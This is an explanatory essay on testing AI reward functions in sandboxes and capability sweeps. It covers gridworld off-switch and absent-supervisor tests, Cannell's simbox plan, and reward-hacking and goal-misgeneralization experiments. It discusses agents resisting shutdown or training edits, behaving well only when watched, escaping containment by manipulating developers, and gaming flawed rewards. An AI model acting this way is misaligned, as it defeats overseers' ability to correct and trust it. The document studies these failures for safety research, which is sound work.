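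Let $c_1$ be the capability at which an agent can interfere with its training, and $c_2$ the capability at which it reliably endorses that training. If the agent reaches $c_2$ first, the handoff should go well. If it reaches $c_1$ first, then between $c_1$ and $c_2$ it can defend the wrong goals and may want to. It is hard to tell these cases apart by testing below $c_1$, because an agent that lets its programmers edit it may approve of the editing or may not realize that it could interfere.

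### Would there be a warning?

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, doubts that experiments on weak systems can settle such matters. In the *Appendices* (2022) to an essay on AI takeover, she imagines a technologically backward alien species that learns a human spaceship will land in ten years and wants to know whether the humans will conquer them. The aliens could experiment on mice, but Cotra thinks they would do better to speculate from what they already believe. She says she made the analogy too extreme on purpose, and she sees significantly more hope in experiments on small AI models, but she takes the analogy more seriously than most machine learning researchers seem to.

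Her reason was that the models of the time lacked the creativity and situational awareness to work out what their trainers would reward and act accordingly. This is less true now. Ngo and colleagues report that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions on topics such as its architecture and training, and current models often detect when they are being tested. But language models got much of this knowledge from text about AI. A small brain-like agent raised in a sandbox has no such text to learn from, so it is much closer to Cotra's mouse.

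Cotra describes experiments that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model can recognize red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict beforehand that it will approach purple ones instead. Many such successes in different domains would suggest that people understand how training fails to produce the most rewarded behavior. Weak agents may be good enough for these experiments, because they test a theory of learning and don't require an agent capable of a takeover.

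How much warning developers get also depends on how quickly the dangerous abilities arrive. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behavior does not. He imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games and simulations. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game and to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes generally capable and starts trying to avoid shutdown. Soares thinks this would happen because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals toward the ones its developers intended.

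Soares relies heavily on human evolution as a precedent. AI researcher Quintin Pope replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that human abilities rose sharply for a reason that does not apply to AI. Each generation learned over a lifetime, but nearly all of that learning was lost when it died. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, and that culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution once it could pass on even one ten-thousandth of that learning.

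AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, so Pope expects capabilities to rise less abruptly, leaving room for experiments. He also notes that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. That is good evidence about performance, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted a model's motives the same way.

If abilities do arrive gradually, sandboxes should catch clumsy versions of many failures. Before an agent could resist shutdown skillfully, it would probably learn that people can switch it off, and its first attempts to resist would be poor. Even the coup comparison partly supports this, since many coups fail because the plotters overestimate their chances, and a weak planner should make that mistake more often than a strong one.

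Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy, and he would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run. He expects developers to waste the extra time, perhaps a couple of years. A commenter on his essay argued that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, alignment methods that work on one should also work on the next. Byrnes answered that people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains, and without anyone giving them new training data. An agent that keeps learning could likewise pass its tests and then become far more capable than it was when tested, with no new version for developers to examine.

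This seems to be the most serious problem with applying the gradual view to brain-like AGI. Small steps between versions give warning only if most of the growth happens between versions. If it happens during deployment, the developers have to keep testing the running agent, which may by then know a lot about them.

Testers also have to react sensibly to the warnings they get. If they penalize each clumsy attempt until the attempts stop, they may have trained the agent to be better at concealment. It would be safer to treat the first attempt as evidence against the reward function and start over with a fresh agent and a different reward. Even this tends to favor reward functions whose failures the testers can't see, so they need an independent reason to think the new one is better.

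### Making a failure easy enough to commit

Testers can simplify a failure until a weak agent can exhibit it, instead of waiting for the required ability to appear. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of such tests on grids no larger than ten by ten. The agent learns from a visible reward, while a hidden performance score measures what the designers wanted. Several of the environments represent failures that would otherwise require considerable competence.

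| Environment | Temptation | What the agent is spared |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | A button disables a tile that would stop the agent half the time | Understanding what shutdown is and who might order it |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present | Working out whether anyone is watching, since the grid displays it |
| Tomato watering | A bucket over the agent's head makes every plant look watered | Finding a way to falsify its own observations |
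| Whisky and gold | A drink earns 5 points but makes most later actions random | Knowing that its program can change |

The off-switch shows that such a test requires little understanding from the agent. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step subtracts 1. If the tile stops the agent, the agent stays there until step 100. If the direct path takes ten steps, walking straight ahead earns 40 points half the time and −100 the other half, averaging −30. Pressing the button first earns 40 minus the length of the detour, which is better if the detour takes fewer than 70 steps. An agent that maximizes reward will learn to press the button, treating it only as a tile that tends to precede higher scores.

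Leike and colleagues call these environments minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves in them is unlikely to behave safely in a more complicated setting. The two learning algorithms they tried earned the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score in the environments where reward and score differ. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm had a mechanism for inferring what the designers wanted. Whether an algorithm passes can also depend on a setting unrelated to the reward function. One algorithm quickly learned to avoid the whisky when it was trained on three steps of reward at a time instead of one.

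An agent can also pass a test by accident. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on the gridworlds, and one model got a nearly perfect hidden score on the off-switch gridworld. It had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked the item up.

Failures were ambiguous too. The models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so their low scores did not show that they were exploiting the supervisor's absence. The researchers then trained four smaller models with reinforcement learning on several of the environments. Before training, all four scored near the floor and looked harmless because they were too incompetent to produce the gap between visible and hidden reward that opened later.

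Gridworlds can also help researchers try out remedies. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to have no preference about how long an episode lasts. Their measure of neutrality is the entropy

$-\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l$

where $p_l$ is the probability that the episode has length $l$. With two possible lengths, an agent that always prolongs the episode scores 0, and one that chooses each length half the time scores 1. The trained agents came close to the best possible neutrality and still did their task well. But they prolonged an episode by stepping on a button. They had no operator to persuade and no way to arrange matters in advance, so the result says little about an agent that does.

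Newer tests use more realistic settings. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) recasts gridworld problems as tasks such as database migration and ticket handling. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded tasks and analyzes agents' reasons for refusing, such as prioritizing the task or doubting the authority behind the request. Gridworld agents can't have such reasons, and an agent capable of them may also recognize that it is being tested.

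Gridworlds have a further limitation for testing reward functions. The tomato environment's reward has a deliberate loophole to see whether a learning algorithm will exploit it, so it tests the learning method $L$ under a reward nobody plans to use. To test $R$, developers would have to keep the intended reward and simplify only the environment. They might put an agent with its planned drives in a sandbox with a lever that prevents further editing, and teach it what the lever does. If the agent pulls the lever, they have an early and inexpensive warning. If it doesn't, a stronger agent still might prevent editing, because it could find ways to do so that nobody had shown it and might have acquired goals it cared more about keeping.

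## Designs for the sandbox test

A gridworld is safe partly because an agent can do very little in it. Cannell would instead let agents grow up in a full simulated world, while withholding the knowledge that could make them dangerous in ours. He calls such a world a simbox, short for simulation sandbox. His essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* is the most developed plan for testing brain-like agents this way (LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment"). The essay reports no experiments, and the agents it calls for do not exist.

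### Growing up in a simbox

The simplest simbox would be a text adventure. The agents would type what they do and say, and a language model would write back what each one sees. A more elaborate simbox might resemble Minecraft, and the most elaborate would look real, usually with a fantasy setting. Several agents would start in the same world knowing almost nothing, and would have to compete and cooperate to survive. Cannell estimated in 2022 that 1,000 high-end graphics chips could run 100 to 1,000 AGIs at human speed or faster, provided the agents shared most of their skills, concepts and memories. Simpler characters, like those in existing games, could make up the rest of the population.

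These worlds have no advanced technology, so magic takes its place and lets testers see what an agent would do with powerful inventions. Magic is hard to master and useful to agents, so it also tests their ability. One spell might stand in for nuclear weapons and another for uploading a mind to a computer, and an agent could work through centuries of invention in one lifetime. The waiter who lies about fish might work at an inn and learn a charm that reveals which guests know nothing about fish. That ability alone was enough to make lying worthwhile in the earlier example.

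Cannell defines alignment as the degree to which an agent steers the world the way other agents would steer it if they could. To measure it, testers have to create situations in which the agent's interests conflict with everyone else's. For example, sharing bread during a famine reveals more about a villager than sharing it after a good harvest. Random panels of people would watch and score such scenes, and narrow AI systems could learn to predict the scores so that testers could evaluate many more scenes. The agents would never receive the scores or learn that the judges exist, so they could not learn what impresses the judges.

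This protects the test from each agent, but not from the design process. The designers see the scores and will drop the designs that did badly and revise the rest. After enough rounds, they may have selected source code whose agents merely look good to the judges, much like the digital organisms that evolved to behave well only during evaluation.

Cannell would also let the judges search the agents' thoughts, which he expects to include a readable inner monologue. Byrnes likes the idea, but says in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* that his own monologue is full of made-up terms that mean something only to him. The blogger Peter McCluskey, who examined the plan in *Blog post review* (2022), expects it would take significant effort to get monologues that translate easily into English.

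### The final choice

In the largest worlds, one agent eventually gains enough magical power to decide everyone's fate. It can either give up its own life to revive all the others and permanently empower them, or rule forever over a world in which they stay dead. The agent passes or fails based on what it does after taking over. Taking over is not itself a failure, since a kind agent might do it to stop a cruel one.

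Testers would also copy the losers, living or dead, out of several finished worlds, let them look around, and ask which world they would like to be resurrected in. Many should choose a world whose winner treated everyone well.

Cannell chose this ending because it resembles the decision he worries about, whether a future AGI will empower people even if it must sacrifice a great deal. The ending would expose a plainly selfish agent, but an agent that makes one heroic sacrifice might still cheat diners over fish. Testers would therefore need small temptations too, and Cannell wants tests that range from simple acts of empathy to taking over a world.

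Researchers would learn little from one run. Cannell expects scores to fluctuate as agents mature from self-interest to altruism, as some children do. His alignment scaling theories would therefore rest on many runs, which amount to a capability sweep across whole societies.

Most agents would never leave the simbox. The developers would use the source code, which Cannell guesses would be about 100,000 lines long, to train a new agent in the real world. He thinks the extra cost could be low. If developing an AGI takes $N$ training runs anyway, the developers can do those in simboxes and add one final run outside.

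### No judgment after death

An agent that expects a god to reward good behavior after death has a selfish reason to behave well. In the waiter example, the god is a manager who discovers every lie. The chance of being caught is 1 no matter how clever the waiter becomes, so a lie is always worth 2 − 10 = −8. Such waiters would stay honest through the whole capability sweep, and the testers would be measuring the strength of their religion. The same source code could produce liars in a world where nobody believed in the god.

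Testers could inspect the agents' minds to find out why they behave well, but *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* warns that doing this for every important decision may take too many resources. Cannell would rather design cultures that don't believe kindness is rewarded after death, or that have a religion whose rules for the afterlife are unrelated to kindness. The Aztecs, for example, reserved a special paradise for people who died by drowning or lightning, and an agent who believed in that would not expect to get there by being kind.

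He considers this harder than preventing escapes, since human societies have so often come to believe in divine judgment. Greek philosophy and Confucianism give him some hope. McCluskey suspects that Cannell overestimates how closely AIs will resemble people, and thinks religions like Christianity need larger populations than anyone could afford to simulate.

He may be right about organized religion, but an agent doesn't need a religion to suspect, correctly, that someone is watching. A bright villager who kept running into temptations might begin to wonder who was putting them there. Testers would have to look for this suspicion at every level of capability, and give less weight to good behavior by agents that have it.

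### Ignorance as containment

Cannell thinks even a clever agent would not work out that it is living in a simulation and escape, because it would have no words for computers or simulations and its senses would fit only the simulated world. He writes that someone raised in a cartoon would have no more reason to accept our reality than we have to accept a world with four dimensions of space.

Ignorance also limits what a capable design can do. Einstein, raised in a village around 400 BCE, might have become a Plato, but more likely a farmer. On this view, the same design becomes dangerous only when it has the knowledge of a technological civilization and enough hardware to use it. Cannell accepts that a moderately superhuman agent that knew it was in a simulation might be hard to contain, because it could at least manipulate people. He would not put one in a simbox, partly because its knowledge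 would spoil the test.

The argument seems reasonable about safety, but the agent's ignorance weakens the evidence from the test. An Einstein who has never heard of algebra can't plan or act nearly as well as the physicist, so testers who watch him farm have the same problem Ev had with her early humans.

McCluskey's main concern about the design is the tension between realism and containment. The simulated world has to resemble ours for good behavior in it to be much evidence of good behavior here, but each added resemblance gives the agents another hint about where they are. He is fairly confident that researchers could prevent escapes if that were their top priority, but moderately worried about what happens when they trade it off against other goals. A godlike agent could conceivably escape by planting something in the results that manipulates the developers who read them. Cannell answers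 that a simbox would not have the computing power to run such an agent.

A realistic sandbox also takes a lot of compute. *Blog post review* suggests that a small village would expose many kinds of psychopathy, but that testers would need something bigger to learn how an agent treats outsiders. McCluskey asks what the AGI equivalent would be of Dunbar's number, the rough limit on how many relationships one person can maintain. Cannell replies that graphics chips already favor training large populations that share memory, so a reasonable number of agents takes little extra compute, and simple game characters take almost none. McCluskey remains skeptical.

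A commenter on the review doubts the plan even with plentiful computing power, because the test is useful only if the other agents are intelligent and humanlike. The commenter doesn't think developers will have such minds without first uploading people. Simple characters do look like a poor substitute, because an agent might correctly conclude that they have no feelings and treat them accordingly. Agents that share most of their memories also pose a problem, because they may find it much easier to understand and sympathize with one another than with people.

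The size of the world matters too. McCluskey worries that agents raised where resources are scarce would be less ambitious than in our world, while agents in a vast universe might try to build a planet-sized computer and discover they can't. Cannell would deal with this by separating mind from matter in the simulated physics, so that the world could look as large as ours even though nothing in it would compute.

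That would stop the agents from building computers, but it would also remove part of the test. An agent in such a world can't copy itself, tamper with the code that calculates its reward, or find out that its thoughts are physical processes, all of which a brain-like AGI could do in our world. World designers could replace the missing options with spells, such as one that creates a double and one that changes the caster's desires, but the agents would also learn a little more about what they are from each spell.

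### Good inside, bad outside

Byrnes wants people to start building the infrastructure for simbox tests now, but he worries that the same code could behave well inside a simbox and dangerously outside it. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, he points out that hiding the concept of computation from the agents would do a lot to prevent escapes but would also make the simbox much less like reality. He thinks the effects of learning about computation are hard to reason about and risky to test in a simbox.

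Cannell has replied that a simbox is a test, not meant to replace a good design. He compares it to ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, which did not by itself produce programs that recognize objects. Researchers still had to find a design that worked. He thinks a wide enough range of worlds would cover the difference from reality, and that this is easier than simulating nuclear weapons because intelligence and altruism do not depend on exact physics. However, the comparison with ImageNet leaves out the consequences of mistakes. Developers can release an image classifier, see which photographs it mislabels, and fix it.

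He also replies that people born in the year 2000 grew up with very different technology from people born 2,000 years earlier, but that this made little difference to human alignment. A useful mechanism for AGI should be at least that robust. The comparison is fair in one respect, since the two groups had nearly the same innate drives and grew up in different worlds, much like agents trained from the same code inside and outside a simbox. People probably care about their friends about as much as they did then. But Ev, who wanted her creations to leave many descendants, would have noticed a big change when contraception arrived. The comparison also doesn't cover some abilities a superhuman AGI might have, because no one in either group could copy themselves or out-think everyone else combined.

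Byrnes raises a further problem that would remain even if the simbox looked exactly like the real world. A brain-like AGI keeps learning after deployment, so the real world is part of its training environment, and the programmers choose only the early part. He compares them to parents, who can often shape how a child behaves at home but may later find that the child has moved to a distant city and settled into habits that suit life there.

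Suppose the waiter grew up in a simbox whose innkeeper caught most lies, and it arrives at a real restaurant with a learned value of −4 for lying and 0 for honesty. Its learning rate is still one half. If it tells one undiscovered lie, it receives 2 points and the value of lying rises to −1. A second undiscovered lie raises the value to +0.5, so the waiter now prefers lying. With a learning rate of 0.01, this would take 110 undiscovered lies, which is still not many over a long career. An honest waiter may never tell the first lie, but passing the childhood test does not guarantee that.

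Byrnes therefore starts from the view that developers should mostly ignore the childhood environment and ask what the reward function will teach the agent in the real world. He calls this oversimplified, because people raised in very different cultures end up with different ideas of a good life, and an AGI might take irreversible actions or lock in its childhood goals before later experience could change them.

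Cannell also wants his agents to keep learning the values of whoever they meet, so that after deployment they would learn ours. A simbox could test part of this by following agents well into adulthood and changing the world around them. The innkeeper might retire and leave a careless nephew in charge, or someone might discover a kind of magic that the agents' upbringing didn't prepare them for. If the agents stay kind through many such changes, the developers have better evidence than they would from a single choice at the end of childhood, though they can only test changes they have thought of.

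### If the agents can suffer

Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to be conscious even if their developers try to avoid it. If he is right, putting them in a simbox full of famines and wars would be cruel. Cannell suggests that designers might avoid or fake some of the pain. Any agent with preferences will find some outcomes worse than others, but he thinks human suffering goes beyond this. For example, an agent that wanted only to keep its options open would never kill itself, as some humans do, because death would leave it with no options.

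He would also save a copy of every agent that matters morally, so that people could revive it later. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* estimates that storing one 10-terabyte mind would cost about $100 a year. Storing all the agents from 300 worlds of 100 agents each would cost $3 million a year, or much less if the agents shared most of their memories. Running a revived agent might eventually cost about $10 a year in electricity, on hardware as efficient as the brain.

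A saved copy doesn't undo what the agent went through, though. If pain is one of the drives in the planned reward function, removing it means testing a different $R$. The final choice is especially hard to stage kindly, because it tests nothing unless the winner believes that the others are really dead. Cannell thinks developers should treat simulated agents as they would want to be treated, but that the danger of unaligned AGI currently outweighs this. Someone who agrees still has a reason to run the smallest worlds that suffice for the test, and to stop each run once the testers have their answer.

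### What a failure or a pass would show

Suppose the winning agent leaves every other agent dead. The testers now know that this combination of reward function, learning method and world can produce such an agent, but they don't know which of the three caused the failure. The sympathy drive may have been too weak, value learning may have stopped before the agent understood its neighbors, or every neighbor it trusted may have robbed it. To find out, the testers would have to change one thing at a time, running the same code in friendlier worlds and a stronger sympathy drive in the original one. They can't ignore the failure even if the sandbox world caused it, because the real world has robbers too.

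A pass is harder to interpret. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent worlds is

$(1-f)^n$

A design with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 worlds without a failure, and a worse design has a smaller chance. So if the testers see no failures in 300 worlds, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 worlds without a failure.

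A 1% failure rate may be far too high. If developers trained 50 separate agents from a design with that rate, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 40%. The bound also applies only to agents of the tested capability in worlds like the tested ones. The formula does not include capability, so running more worlds at the same capability level can't extend the result to a stronger agent.

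Getting independent results from a simbox is a serious difficulty. An agent that lives at human speed takes about 20 years to grow up, which is too long to wait. Cannell proposes putting copies of one agent into, say, 100 worlds and merging what they learn, so that each learns almost 100 times faster. But copies that share their memories will tend to make the same choices. In the worst case they all choose alike, and the effective sample size is only the number of separately trained agents.

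| Separately trained agents across 300 worlds | 95% upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 95% |

Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI might run 1,000 times faster than a person, which would fit a 20-year childhood into a week and make separate training practical. Cannell thinks such a large speedup is unlikely on current types of chip.

If the judges notice only half of all failures, a clean record in 300 independent worlds allows a true failure rate of up to about 2%. Testers could estimate how many failures the judges miss by secretly including some agents they trained to be selfish.

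Repeated redesign causes a subtler error, because a design can pass by chance. Suppose developers try 20 designs, each of which fails in 1% of worlds. Each design has about a 5% chance of passing in all 300 test worlds, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 63%. The developers would pick that design and believe they had improved it. They should test their final choice again in worlds they didn't use to choose it.

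For a result to be useful at the next level of capability, the testers would have to record:

- the exact reward and learning code, including every planned change in the drives and whether each agent reached it
- how many agents they trained separately, and which ones shared memories
- each agent's particular abilities, such as how far ahead it plans and how well it predicts others
- the temptations each agent met, what it stood to gain, and how likely it was to be caught
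- what the agents believed about gods, observers and the nature of their world
- how strongly the learned parts of the reward, such as the sympathy predictor, responded when the agent could gain by cheating
- how the agents' behavior changed after childhood
- every run that the testers stopped, merged or discarded, and why
- how many of the planted failures the judges missed
- what the testers had predicted before the run

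The prediction takes the least effort to record and is the easiest to leave out. If testers write down beforehand which temptations a slightly stronger agent will give in to, and they are right several times in a row, they have some reason to trust their next prediction. Without these predictions, testers know only that a series of agents behaved well, and can't tell whether they themselves understood why.

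## Experiments that raise capability under a fixed reward

Nobody has built a simbox, but researchers have run smaller capability sweeps and compared the agents' behavior with what the designers wanted. The agents steer simulated cars, play video games, share food or write code. The smaller agents resemble a brain-like AGI in one important way, since all their goals come from reward. But they are very narrow, and most don't plan with a learned model of the world.

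### Nine flawed rewards

The closest experiment to the proposed test is probably still Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents in four simulators: cars on a highway, an epidemic in a city modeled on Austin, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each one they wrote a true reward, which scored what the designers wanted, and one or more flawed proxy rewards. Each agent trained only on a proxy. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road.

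The researchers measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did larger networks earn less true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Mean speed in place of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
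| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for illness | No |
| Epidemic | No penalty for political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of total cost | Yes, without a jump |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt changes phase transitions, meaning capability thresholds at which an agent's behavior changes qualitatively.

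The third row is the clearest example. The agent controls a car on a ramp, and the proxy rewards the mean speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there.

An invented example shows how keeping a car on the ramp can raise the proxy reward, mean speed. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, all with 2 kilometers to go. If the car merges, all 20 drive at 20 meters per second and arrive in 100 seconds. If it stays parked, the other 19 drive at 25 meters per second and arrive in 80 seconds. Mean speed rises from 20 to 23.75 meters per second, even counting the parked car as zero. Mean commute time, which the proxy doesn't measure, gets worse once the parked car's trip takes more than eight minutes.

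This also suggests why the change is sudden. An agent that can carry out both strategies will use whichever earns more reward, so a small improvement in ability can make it switch, even if the reward from each strategy changes smoothly.

The other failures are less clear-cut. In the epidemic, larger agents imposed restrictions early, before hospitals filled up, which kept both illness and average restrictions low. Many people would call that good policy, but it counts as a failure because the true reward also penalizes the political damage from restricting people who can't yet see a reason for it. In the insulin case, larger agents lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units, and the larger agents must have used more than that for each visit they avoided.

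A flawed reward can also be harmless, as in Riverraid. Larger agents trained to survive without shooting flew better and passed more checkpoints, which raised the real game score. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start while the clock ran.

### More than one kind of capability

Network size is a crude measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues tried three others. They trained Riverraid agents for longer, let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, and gave the epidemic agent more accurate information by testing more of the population. True reward fell in all three cases, though only slightly in the epidemic.

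In Riverraid, a capability sweep that varied only network size would have missed a reward flaw that did harm with longer training. Giving too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew. But when the researchers trained an agent for longer on a proxy with this flaw, true reward first rose and then fell.

When the agents had finer control and better information, the proxy reward stayed roughly level while the true reward fell. Developers who could see only the proxy they wrote would not have noticed the fall. Checking that the proxy usually agrees with the true reward doesn't help much either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases examined, including cases where the agents exploited the difference.

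The researchers then tested whether automatic detectors could flag the bad agents. Each detector measured how differently an agent would act from a trusted agent, usually one with a small network, in the same situations. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. A detector based on the average difference scored 88.9% on one traffic task but 45.2% on the epidemic task. Another, based on the range of differences, scored 88.1% on the epidemic task but 57.1% on a different traffic task. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

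These scores are rough because they rest on only 10 to 23 agents per task. More importantly, the detectors can flag a dangerous agent only after someone has trained it, which is acceptable for a simulated car but not for a superhuman AGI.

### A curve that rises and then falls

Phase transitions make extrapolation harder, but some failures follow a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, a large reward model replaced the human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from most of these labels. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the large model, treating its score as the true reward.

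The simplest way to optimize is called best-of-$n$. The language model writes $n$ answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The larger $n$ is, the further the chosen answers move from what the language model would normally write. Gao and colleagues measured this distance as

$d = \sqrt{\log n - (n-1)/n}$

which is the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They found that the true reward follows

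$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$

Here $\alpha$ is how fast the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ is how fast the proxy's errors catch up.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the true reward is 0.9 at $d = 1$ and 1.6 at $d = 2$. It peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$, returns to zero at $d = 10$, and is negative beyond that. The best-fitting line through the origin for the first two points has a slope of 0.82 and misses them by less than 0.1, but it predicts a reward of 9.8 at $d = 12$, where the true reward is −2.4.

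Someone who knows the right formula can do better if the measurements are accurate. Suppose the first measurement is exactly 0.9 and the second is slightly off.

| Reward measured at $d = 2$ | Fitted $\alpha$ | Fitted $\beta$ | Predicted peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.15 | $d = 3.5$ |
| 1.6 | 1.00 | 0.10 | $d = 5$ |
| 1.7 | 0.95 | 0.05 | $d = 9.5$ |
| 1.8 | 0.90 | 0 | no peak |

An error of 0.1 nearly doubles the distance to the predicted peak, and an error of 0.2 removes the peak. Real studies have many more than two points, but the same problem arises whenever all of them lie on the early part of the curve.

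The choice of formula matters even more. When Gao and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, their results fit $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta \approx 0.144$, this curve also passes through 0.9 and 1.6, but it peaks at about $d = 188$ instead of 5. Real data don't always show which formula is right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, for models trained directly on preferences without a separate reward model, a quadratic curve in $d$ fits about as well as the logarithmic one.

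Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. This is impressive, although $d$ grows so slowly with $n$ that the prediction only raised the maximum $d$ from about 2.4 to 3.2.

But $d$ measures optimization, not general ability. In best-of-$n$, the language model is the same at $n = 1$ and $n = 60{,}000$, and only the amount of selection differs. Even as a measure of optimization, $d$ can't be compared across methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement. The researchers tried only two sizes of language model, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same $d$. That is mildly reassuring about size, but two sizes are too few to reveal a threshold. The researchers also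 warn that their curves may no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs were not.

A formula is more trustworthy if there is some reason for it besides a good fit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one for this setting. They treat optimization as choosing the best of many independent, normally distributed options using a limited number of comparisons. They prove that the gain in true reward then grows roughly as

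$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the model may move, measured as $d^2$. In experiments with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this explained 97 to 99% of the variation. It also tells developers when to stop, since moving further than about $\log M$ gains nothing and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Data run out of usefulness quickly too. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and so raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. All of this is about how much a proxy can support, though, and the ability of the agent doing the optimizing doesn't appear in the formula.

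### A correct reward and a wrong goal

In all these experiments the reward was flawed. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that were given a correct reward and still learned the wrong goal. The best-known of them plays CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. It gets 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

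They produced the same kind of failure in three other games. A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. A third agent earned points by opening chests with keys. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys were plentiful it kept collecting them long after it had enough for every chest.

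These experiments varied the environment, not the agent's capability, but they matter for a capability sweep because the failure is visible only in agents with some competence. An agent that can't get past the first obstacle misses the coin wherever it is, and testers would reasonably attribute this to poor jumping. As agents improve, more of them reach the end of the level, and those that do look successful as long as the coin stays there. Greater capability would not expose the wrong goal unless the environment also changed.

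In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that agents learned to go for the coin anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. But the mouse kept relying on location until its cheese had appeared over quite a large part of the maze. It seems hard to know in advance how much variety a new agent needs, or which features of the sandbox to vary.

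The CoinRun agent has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates value, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts had learned different wrong goals. A brain-like AGI would choose plans by their estimated value, so it might generalize differently from the CoinRun agent.

### Newer sweeps point in different directions

Experiments from 2026 suggest that greater capability does not consistently increase or decrease how much an agent exploits a flawed reward. Most of these experiments use language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge from human text and so are less similar to a brain-like AGI than the small agents are.

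In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One of their rewards depended only on the form of the answer and strongly encouraged refusal. The share of answers that exploited it was 42.6% for the 2-billion-parameter model, 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. So hacking fell with size, the opposite of what happened with the car on the ramp. But the reward still harmed the largest model, whose answers were worse than before this training in 54.9% of comparisons.

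The learning method also affected how often models hacked the reward. Under a more extreme reward, given for a single stock phrase, DAPO produced hacking in 67.2% of answers at 2 billion parameters and 45.5% at 8 billion. Another method, GRPO, stayed between 48% and 53% at every size tested. GRPO therefore looks much safer than DAPO in the smallest model but no safer in the largest, so a team that used small models to choose its learning method could easily choose the wrong one.

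*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a third answer. Its experiment trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with the same weak grader for all three. A panel of stronger graders scored the larger models higher, but the share of the weak grader's newly awarded points that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate at every size.

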